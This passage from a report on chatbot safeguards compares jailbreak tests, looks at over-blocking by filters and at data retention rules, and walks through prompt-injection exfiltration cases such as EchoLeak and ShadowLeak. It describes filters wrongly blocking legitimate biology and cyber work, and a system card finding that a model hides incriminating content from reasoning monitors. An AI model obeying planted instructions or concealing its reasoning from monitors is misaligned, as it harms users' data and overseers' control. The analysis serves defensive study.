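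Data from a public attack contest support Davies's earlier point that resistance depends more on investment in defences than on a model's ability. Models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Cisco's results also support this point, since multi-turn attacks succeeded about half as often against GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano as against the larger GPT-5.4.

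The institute does not name the systems in these comparisons because it set out to describe trends rather than rank products. The comparisons are therefore less useful to a buyer. They also cover only models released up to October 2025.

### Why the results are compatible

Tests of OpenAI's models show how three such different verdicts can all be correct. A quarter of Cisco's multi-turn attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either of the next two flagship models it tested. According to the New York Times report described earlier, the AI Security Institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model as of May 2026.

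Much of the difference comes from the subjects tested. Cisco's attacks included requests for profanity and specialised advice, for which a maker may accept some failures to avoid annoying ordinary users. FAR.AI tested only requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, where makers have invested most. The two also set different thresholds for success. If a method worked on a quarter of FAR.AI's requests in every subject, it would not count as a universal jailbreak, while Cisco would record a success rate of 25%.

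The remaining difference is the attacker. FAR.AI's software assembled its attacks in advance and sent them regardless of how the target responded. The institute's experts could study each refusal, work out which safeguard had caused it and try something new. A model that withstands 1,500 prepared attacks may still fail when experts spend a few hours adapting their attacks to its refusals.

AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, to help with cyberattacks. One of the article's writers had worked on research that found universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, and so knows the limits of a test that finds no jailbreak.

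The institute did not name the systems it tested, so outsiders cannot check more strictly whether its results conflict with FAR.AI's. If FAR.AI's low-effort, prepared attacks had broken a system that took the institute's experts seven hours to break, one of the two results would probably be wrong.

### What filters add

OpenAI's published tests suggest that much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance came from the safeguards around the model. Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, yet FAR.AI could not find a universal cyber jailbreak for the version that customers use. The two sets of attacks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but classifier filters are the likely explanation.

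These filters are more varied than the simple input and output checks of a few years ago. Timm and colleagues describe three places where a provider can look for signs of misuse. A text filter can catch plainly harmful material, but an attacker may get past it by encoding the text or spreading a request over several messages. A provider can also train a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. Such a classifier is often harder to fool, because if the model can interpret a disguised request, the request's meaning must still be represented somewhere inside the model.

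The provider can also inspect the model's written reasoning. If an attacker tells the model to encode its answer, the reasoning may still be readable and reveal what the answer is about. This evidence may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The tests mainly concerned the model's own misbehaviour, not jailbreaks by users, but a monitor that reads reasoning relies on the same text to detect both.

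The best direct evidence of how the layers work together comes from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of the model with different safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version without the biology classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated model that refused all the requests even with the classifiers off.

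The layered defences worked on this benchmark, but testing only the finished product would have missed the gap behind the classifiers. This is a good argument for letting outsiders test before release. SecureBio got access on October 26, reported preliminary findings four days later and received the updated versions on November 6, eleven days before the public did.

Attackers can also get past filters with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search described earlier, which the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026. It generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left out such techniques because they need a long and expensive search against a live model.

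Providers can also detect a long search for a jailbreak from the attacker's behaviour. As well as blocking individual messages, they look for suspicious patterns across an account and ban people who misuse the service. OpenAI treats higher-risk accounts more strictly and gives its systems safety signals from a user's earlier conversations. These signals should help against someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking chats. They should also make repeated attempts riskier, although a determined attacker can open new accounts or move to another company. FAR.AI's announcement describes such an attacker as racing to find a weak model before attracting enough attention to be caught.

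Account monitoring may explain some of the gap between test results and ordinary misuse, but there is little public evidence about its effect. Companies publish refusal rates far more readily than the number of attackers they detect, and they cannot count those who go undetected.

This inspection uses computing power, because each filter or monitor is another program that has to examine the traffic. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for harmful actions by the model whenever customers use it with tools. OpenAI described the computing cost as significant but gave no figure. Such costs lead to higher prices, slower service or lower profits, which may be one reason safeguards differ so much between providers.

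### What makers report about newer models

OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself more resistant. On the cybersecurity tests that Sol refused 59% of the time, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, so the share of attacks that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

That comparison probably overstates the newer model's advantage. For the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, OpenAI had automated attackers write prompts designed to beat its earlier models. The company points out that those models were therefore bound to score badly. An attack tailored to Sol may fail against Astra just because the models differ, even if a new attack written for Astra would work just as well. As a sensible precaution, OpenAI had an attacker that it had not used in Astra's training write half of the prompts. It also ran multi-turn attacks with other attackers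 unlike those used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

In the multi-turn test, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it gave no harmful help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts, which is a stricter measure than an average refusal rate. OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests without its production filters, so the results cover only one layer of the product.

Anthropic's claims about its own models rely more on how severe the jailbreaks that people find are. Anthropic wrote that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and Amazon's researchers soon broke them. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, the most serious kind, for Fable 5.1.

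Anthropic's claim is consistent with the June study, in which Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than the older Fable 5. The study counted harmful answers on many subjects, while Anthropic claims only that nobody is known to have found a jailbreak of the worst kind. The claim would be more informative if outsiders knew how hard people had looked for one.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that it had room for improvement in parts of child safety. The company says it largely fixed these problems by changing the system prompt of its own chatbot. Products that developers build on the API without that prompt would not automatically get the fix.

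These reports come from the companies that sell the models. The newest independent assessments, the Cisco and FAR.AI rankings and the AI Security Institute's trends report, all predate GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Google's position is the most uncertain. Its models were easy to jailbreak in both rankings, but a company can improve quickly once it invests in layered defences. FAR.AI attributes Anthropic's and OpenAI's strong results to more than a year of such work.

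### Harmless requests that get blocked

A filter can block nearly all attacks if its maker lets it block enough legitimate work too. Limiting these mistakes is difficult mostly because legitimate conversations far outnumber attacks. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and a filter catches 95% of those attempts but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it would block 95 of the 100 attempts and 9,999 innocent conversations, so more than 99% of its blocks would be mistakes. For even half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one innocent conversation in 10,500.

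Real filters may be better or worse than this one, but the imbalance exists wherever attackers are rare. It helps explain why a small error rate can produce many complaints. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker Opus 4.8, so nearly one session in 20 may have involved one. The article says that examples of triggered filters spread quickly online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive.

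Anthropic said that after the August change to the biology filter, those users would see far fewer switches on everyday questions, such as how to interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms. This shows that some of them had been asking ordinary medical questions, which have little to do with weapons development. The change is less reassuring for public-health staff and biologists, because their ordinary questions can look much more like dangerous ones than a patient's do.

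Switching to a weaker model is gentler than refusing because the user still gets an answer, which may be just as good for simple questions. But a specialist who chose the strongest model for a difficult problem loses the extra capability she paid for. OpenAI offers something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Cybersecurity is especially hard to safeguard because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The AI Security Institute observes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without hurting legitimate users. A filter can block detailed questions about spreading a pathogen with little effect on most people, but blocking every question about software flaws would make a chatbot useless to the people who repair them.

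Chatbot makers have mostly erred on the side of caution. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin and accepts that its filters will block some harmless and borderline work. Anthropic says these filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says the model's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users.

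A company can achieve a tenfold rise in blocked activity by making its filter stricter, or an 85% fall in switches to a weaker model by making it more lenient, so neither figure shows that the filter has become more accurate. To show improvement, a company has to report errors on harmful and harmless requests together. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both, so it was safer without refusing more. The chart describes the model without its filters, which a user of the finished product also has to get past.

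A chatbot can likewise refuse few harmless requests in one area and many in another. Anthropic found that Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing or bias, but people complained about the biology and cyber filters. A novelist and a microbiologist could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how restrictive the model is.

### Documented misuse

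People have used chatbots for serious harm, but the known cases are a weak measure of how often jailbreaks lead to it. Timm and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used AI to plan the explosion. They also cite a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, and research by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge on the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of leading models in combat and daily operations. As an example of a state using a model in cyberattacks, they give what Anthropic called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, which the company said in 2025 it had disrupted. AI Frontiers adds that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks for hacking.

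The strength of the evidence for these cases varies greatly. Allegations in a lawsuit are unproven claims, and a company that reports an attack on its own service chooses what to disclose. It is also often unclear how much the chatbot contributed, because a person planning an attack may ask it for facts that a search engine would have supplied, or for help with an ordinary part of the plan.

Many harmful uses do not require a jailbreak. A terrorist group can simply ask a chatbot to translate a document or explain a piece of equipment, and no sensible filter would block the request. The institute's testers got direct answers even to some overtly malicious requests. Jailbreak success rates therefore omit two large classes of misuse: harmless-looking requests with a harmful purpose, and forbidden requests that the safeguards fail to detect.

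In some of its evaluations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has begun to use long conversations about violence or self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention, though the whole conversation does. The company reports significant gains over earlier models. Such conversations give providers another reason to consider a user's history, which requires them to keep and examine more of what people write.

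FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute disagree about how much good strong safeguards on a few chatbots can do. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one chatbot will try others, so the weakest leading model largely determines the danger. By its figures, someone stopped by Fable 5 could jailbreak Grok 4.5 for the price of a restaurant meal. The AI Security Institute sees more value in defending the best models even if others remain weak. New dangerous abilities usually appear first in the most capable systems, and developing a model with the same abilities becomes cheaper over time. Strong safeguards on those systems can delay when an ability becomes widely available, which gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

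The institute's argument is persuasive when one company is clearly ahead and has defended its model well, but much weaker when several companies offer similar abilities and only some protect their products. FAR.AI's results suggest that the second situation held in July 2026, at least for attackers whose needs Grok or Gemini could meet.

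## How attackers have reached users' data

Attackers can reach a chatbot user's data through the model, the application around it, or the systems of the provider and its suppliers. Security researchers found most of the publicly known flaws of 2025 and 2026 and reported them privately for the makers to fix. Most of these cases therefore show what an attacker could have taken, and only one involves an actual theft.

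### EchoLeak

The best-documented route to users' data through a model is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant, built into Microsoft's office programs, can read the emails and files that its user can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security got Copilot to send such material to an outsider.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email that looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When she later asked Copilot a question about her work, the software that gathers relevant documents could pick up the attacker's email along with internal files. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and put confidential details into its answer, formatted so that the application sent them to the attacker's server when it displayed the answer. At most,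 the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a rule limited which websites the application could load content from. The attack got past all three. The website rule failed because a Microsoft service on the approved list would pass the request on to other sites.

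Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on June 11. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. In both records, the attack needs no account and no action by the user.

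Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being used to steal data from a deployed product. That fairly describes the demonstration, but no customer is known to have lost data.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, an attacker could use invisible text in an email to make it find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's browser, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of an attack on real users.

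### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Suppose an email says, "Please send the signed contract to Maria." The assistant should report this request if the user asked for a summary of the email, but it may need to carry the request out if she asked it to deal with her inbox. The right response also depends on how far she trusts the sender.

David C lists three ways developers try to make models tell instructions from data: detecting injected instructions, training the model to give priority to its proper instructions, and marking outside text as data. He argues that all three impose the distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it. These methods can make an attack less likely to work, but the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, including one that marked trusted text, mostly failed against attacks adapted to them.

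Blocking known phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. He recommends limiting what a model can do. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack, and the early failures may reveal it.

He worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. Websites adopted databases faster than they adopted protection, and the attacks peaked around 2010. They became rare only after a decade of leaks led to safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software in much the same way, but they will have no complete fix to adopt later.

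### How often hidden instructions still work

The newest models follow planted instructions much less often than models from earlier in 2026. The most recent comparison is *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, which includes Claude Fable 5.2. *FrontierBreach* tested models as agents on realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, with added attacks based on ones PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. The table gives the results for eight of the 22 models.

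| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Meta Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| xAI Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The order of the top few models is uncertain. All the percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% would be five successes. PromptArmor also seems to have run each scenario five times. If so, a single scenario that worked every time could account for Carbon's whole score, and the true margins of error would be wider than the published ones. The large gaps, such as the one between Astra and Grok 4.5, are far too big to be due to chance.

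PromptArmor has an interest in reporting high attack success rates, and it advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks. It also tested models as agents rather than in their makers' finished apps, which may block an action or ask the user to confirm it.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet a third of PromptArmor's attacks on it succeeded. These results are a warning to buyers, because a company can evidently protect a model well against its own users but much less well against outsiders. The pattern was reversed for Gemini, though across different versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to jailbreak, while the Gemini 4 models resisted injections best.

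Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower than the 10.0% attack success rate that PromptArmor measured. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These results don't contradict PromptArmor's, since the attacks and tasks differed, but "solved" seems premature given all of them. Even zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

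A low success rate also protects a company less than it seems to, because an attacker can send the same email to many people with little extra effort. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of working, 100 emails would have a 91% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts wouldn't be independent if every employee used the same assistant, so the chance of at least one success could be much lower, or the same email could work on nearly everyone.

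The same model can be more vulnerable in some settings than in others. VentureBeat reported that in a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that rate to 57.1%.

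Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 calls the model the company's most robust so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. In its injection tests, Anthropic sensibly included the switch to Opus 4.8 that follows some blocked requests, because an attack that reaches the user through Opus 4.8 does just as much harm.

Two other findings are reasons not to rely on a good score for long. In the public contest that CAISI helped analyse, attacks that worked against the more robust models were especially likely to work against weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who breaks the best model may therefore be able to break several others with the same attack. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests no longer reveal much. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt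 injection may never be fully solved.

### What Lockdown Mode restricts

OpenAI assumes that some injections will work, so it built Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that tries to keep the data from leaving. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on February 13 for Enterprise, Edu and other plans for organisations. Starting June 4, OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

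According to OpenAI's help page, the company's *Lockdown Mode* setting restricts ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that it sends no live requests to outside sites. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web or downloading files for analysis. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks live access to connected services where such access would conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps stay available, so the level of protection may differ considerably between companies that use Lockdown Mode.

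To steal data by injection, an attacker needs a chatbot that can read private material, a way to put hostile text in front of it, and a way to get the data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT closes off ways to get data out. Willison (2026) welcomed its use of fixed rules rather than an AI system's judgement, which a devious enough attack could subvert. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against determined data theft. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode and describes it as suited to people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. That may be reasonable advice about who is likely to be a target, but it does not address the weakness Willison identified in the default settings.

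With the setting on, hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The setting does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or the use of chats for training, and Codex keeps its network access. Users can also turn it off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't escape, and lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques as remaining risks.

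### Two flaws in ChatGPT's web-page preview

ChatGPT can display code in a conversation as a small working web page. Because the code could come from anyone, the application runs it in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it cannot read the rest of the ChatGPT page. In autumn 2026, two security companies disclosed separate ways out of that sandbox.

Check Point found that the preview could open new windows that escaped the sandbox's restrictions. Content in such a window could send data to an outside server even with Lockdown Mode on (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, and the details became public in early November. Nobody has publicly reported a victim.

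Accounts differ on what the victim had to do. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News that an attacker could steal data in the desktop application without the user clicking anything. 송 (2026), in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*, a Korean news report, identifies that application as ChatGPT Classic. Allan (2026), in *ChatGPTs ekstra sikkerhed er usikker*, a Danish news report, writes that the user in the researchers' test did not click a link or approve the transfer.

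However, that test used a custom chatbot with malicious instructions, and the other routes were a crafted prompt and a shared chat. In each case, content from the attacker first had to enter the victim's conversation. "Zero-click" seems to describe only what happened after that. Check Point also showed that an attacker could use the window to display a fake ChatGPT update, a trick that depended on persuading the victim to click.

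The press also disagreed about how much was exposed. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to the entire chat history, while Allan describes information from the conversation, and 송 describes the whole conversation and files. The narrower accounts seem more likely to be right. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two preview flaws were different, and that the other flaw was the one that let an attacker send requests to ChatGPT as the victim.

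The security company Parameter found the other flaw. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a link to a shared conversation could run an attacker's code in the ChatGPT session of any signed-in user who opened it. The sandbox worked as intended, but another component of the main ChatGPT page accepted messages from the preview without checking who had sent them, and a message could carry content that the main page then treated as its own. This is a form of cross-site scripting, an old type of web flaw that, according to David C, can be properly fixed, as SQL injection can.

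Parameter's code listed a victim's conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to the company's server. Goyal writes that the team could essentially take over the account. The team confirmed only that the code could read and send private conversations, in tests between separate accounts and not on real users. The takeover claim is still plausible, because the code had the same access as the user's own browser session. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that Parameter did not report any real-world use.

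In the most reliable version of the attack, the victim opened the link and then clicked the Preview button. A later version opened the preview automatically, so the victim only had to open the link. Goyal mentions only the automatic version in his summary, but he describes both in his detailed write-up, where he says the automatic one worked three times in a separate account.

Parameter reported the flaw on October 18. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its severity to the highest category, and fixed it by October 26. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, reports that OpenAI paid $5,000, which he thought was low for such a serious flaw. OpenAI offers ten times as much for a universal biology jailbreak. Such a jailbreak could contribute to far worse harm, but the larger reward gives researchers looking for paid work a clear reason to attack the model first.

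ChatGPT has also failed to keep its parts separate in other ways. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published in March, describes an unnoticed internet connection from the supposedly isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt, or a custom chatbot built for the purpose, could use it to leak messages and uploaded files without the user's knowledge. In September, Check Point Research reported a hidden channel between different users' accounts. Check Point sells security products and gains from the publicity, but OpenAI's fixes are good evidence that at least the two preview flaws were real.

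### Failures at providers and their suppliers

Users' data can also leak without an attack on the chatbot, or without any attacker. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the problem to a bug in the software that connected ChatGPT to a cache, a fast temporary store of data. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could go to another user.

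The fault may also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses, and partial card details of about 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. No attacker was involved, and these subscribers had done nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the fault before bringing the service back.

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into its web analytics supplier, Mixpanel, and copied data about people with API accounts. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations but, according to OpenAI, no conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details. The affected customers could not have prevented the theft, and many had probably never heard of Mixpanel. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that criminals might use the data to write convincing fraudulent messages. The theft exposed much less sensitive material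 than the researchers reached in their demonstrations. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a more basic failure in January 2025, when it left a database open to the internet.

### Would a better model have prevented these cases?

A model that no one could jailbreak would still have been open to EchoLeak, because collecting project files and including them in an answer is ordinary office work that no safety rule forbids. Making the model perfectly obedient would help only if it obeyed the right people, since a model that followed every instruction it read would be the easiest to steal data from.

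A model that followed instructions only from its user and deployer would have prevented both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. David C doubts that developers can build such a model with present technology, although the newest models come much closer than those of early 2025.

It is less clear whether the ideal model would have prevented the Lockdown Mode bypass and the hidden connection that Check Point reported in March. The model would have ignored the instructions if an attacker had planted them in a document. But in Check Point's Lockdown test they came from the builder of a custom chatbot, whose instructions the model is normally supposed to follow. If somebody tricks a user into pasting in a malicious prompt, the instructions come from the user, whom the model is also normally supposed to follow. To prevent these attacks, a model would have to recognise that an instruction it would normally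 follow was against the user's interests, and refuse it.

The model could have done little about the shared-link flaw beyond refusing to write the attacker's web page, if it had recognised what the page was for. Once the page existed, the attack ran in the victim's browser without further involvement from a model. Improving the model would not have affected the 2023 caching fault, the theft from Mixpanel or DeepSeek's open database.

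Ordinary software controls could have stopped or weakened all these attacks. If the Copilot application had not loaded outside content automatically, the EchoLeak attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. Microsoft has since reportedly added options that keep outside emails away from Copilot in some situations. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot may then miss information its user needs.

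## What providers keep, reuse and disclose

Protecting users' data takes more than keeping attackers out. Data protection law requires an organisation to have a legal basis for using personal information, to tell people what it will do with that information, and to delete it once the organisation no longer needs it. A provider that trained a model on its customers' medical questions without a legal basis would be breaking European law even if nobody outside the company ever saw the questions.

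The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out six legal bases for using personal data. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google relies on consent to use people's voice and video recordings to improve its services, but on "legitimate interests" for typed chats. An organisation can rely on legitimate interests without asking people first, provided those interests outweigh the effect on them, and they can then object. Google can therefore use European users' typed chats for training without their consent.

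A provider can lose its users' trust without breaking any law if it uses their chats in ways they don't expect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash probably doesn't expect a contractor to read the question. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in the ways people expect in the setting where they shared it.

### Training on conversations

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft train their models on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. They do not train on conversations from business accounts unless the customer agrees. Paying more for a personal account makes no difference at OpenAI, where training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans alike, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*

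In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on users' chats. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) described the change as giving users a choice, while Field, in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*, wrote that the company would train on chats unless users opted out. Both descriptions are fair, because existing users had to decide by October 8 to keep using Claude, but the switch in the pop-up was already set to allow training. For users who left it on, Anthropic extended the time it could keep their data from 30 days to five years.

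Providers may train on some conversations even after a user opts out. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off but then rates an answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Codex has a separate setting for training on a user's full working environment. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train the models that enforce its rules, even if the user has opted out, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*.

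Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Gemini saves a user's chats and whether Google trains on them, so users who opt out of training also lose their saved history and access to some connected apps. OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of training and keep their history.

Microsoft uses Copilot history to personalise advertisements if the user's settings allow it. Google states that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements. OpenAI promises not to share conversations with advertisers, but this does not rule out OpenAI itself using them to choose advertisements.

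In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford examined the privacy policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, four appeared to include children's chats in training, and some kept chats indefinitely. The policies also often left out essential information. Because the study relied on these documents, its findings cover what the companies permit themselves to do, which may be more than they actually do.

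The defaults have changed little since. Microsoft now seems to train on data from more countries. In *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024), Microsoft excluded consumers in the European Economic Area until further notice. By August 2026 Europe was no longer on its list of excluded countries, which included Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18, and OpenAI lets parents control training for teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to personalise advertisements in many countries.

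### Retention and human review

When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from her screen at once, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually delete it from their own systems within 30 days. But a file that ChatGPT has saved separately survives the deletion of the chat in which the user uploaded it, as OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* points out. If Anthropic's safety software flags a chat, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

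When human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years. It disconnects the copy from the user's account, so the copy remains even if the user deletes the chat. This gives the user's identity some protection but removes their control over the copy, and the text may still identify them. For example, a reader who knows the area could identify a user from a question that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an employer.

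Reviewers read only some conversations. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read them when investigating abuse or security incidents, providing support, handling legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. Turning off Google's Keep Activity setting stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services, but they may still read them to protect users or the public. Microsoft does not let users opt out of human review. It also works with outside research organisations that can examine Copilot logs, for example to study how people look for extremist material.

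Business customers get stronger privacy promises than personal users do. Google tells organisations using Workspace, its office suite, that it will not let people review their content without permission. However, a business account can give an employer more control over an employee's conversations than a personal account would. Workspace administrators decide how long Gemini keeps conversations, and Anthropic's compliance service for organisations stores transcripts of some sessions run on employees' own machines for six years unless the organisation sets a different limit. An employee who asks a private question from her work account instead of her personal one may keep it from the people who train the provider's models but leave it in her employer's records.

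### Keeping nothing, and the safety argument against it

Companies that build on an API can sometimes arrange for the provider to store no prompts or answers after processing them. Providers call this zero data retention, but features that rely on stored files or continuing conversations still need to store them. Google also keeps prompts and answers for 30 days if a developer connects Gemini to Google Search, and the developer can't turn this off. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report.

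In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring at least 30 days' data retention for Fable 5 and its other most capable models, even for customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The requirement may conflict with a hospital's or bank's promise to its own clients that no outside company would keep their information.

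Business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstated the change, since the rule was still the default in late November, although eligible customers could use the Fable models without retention for a limited time. Anthropic intends to move these customers to a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

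OpenAI chose a similar design. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations while they stay in the customer's own storage. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of any problem. This seems better than making customers choose between privacy and the best models, though there is little public evidence yet on how well it catches misuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for some models. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read the content that its software flags.

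### The terms compared

The table sets out the four companies' standard terms. Legal duties and abuse investigations can extend any of the retention periods. The last column gives the date the terms applied.

| Service | Training by default | Usual retention | Main choices | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Turn off training; use temporary chats | December 2, 2026 |
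| OpenAI, business | No | Set by the customer on Enterprise and Edu plans | Opt in to training | January 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; longer for some features | Zero retention, with approval | November 6, 2026 |
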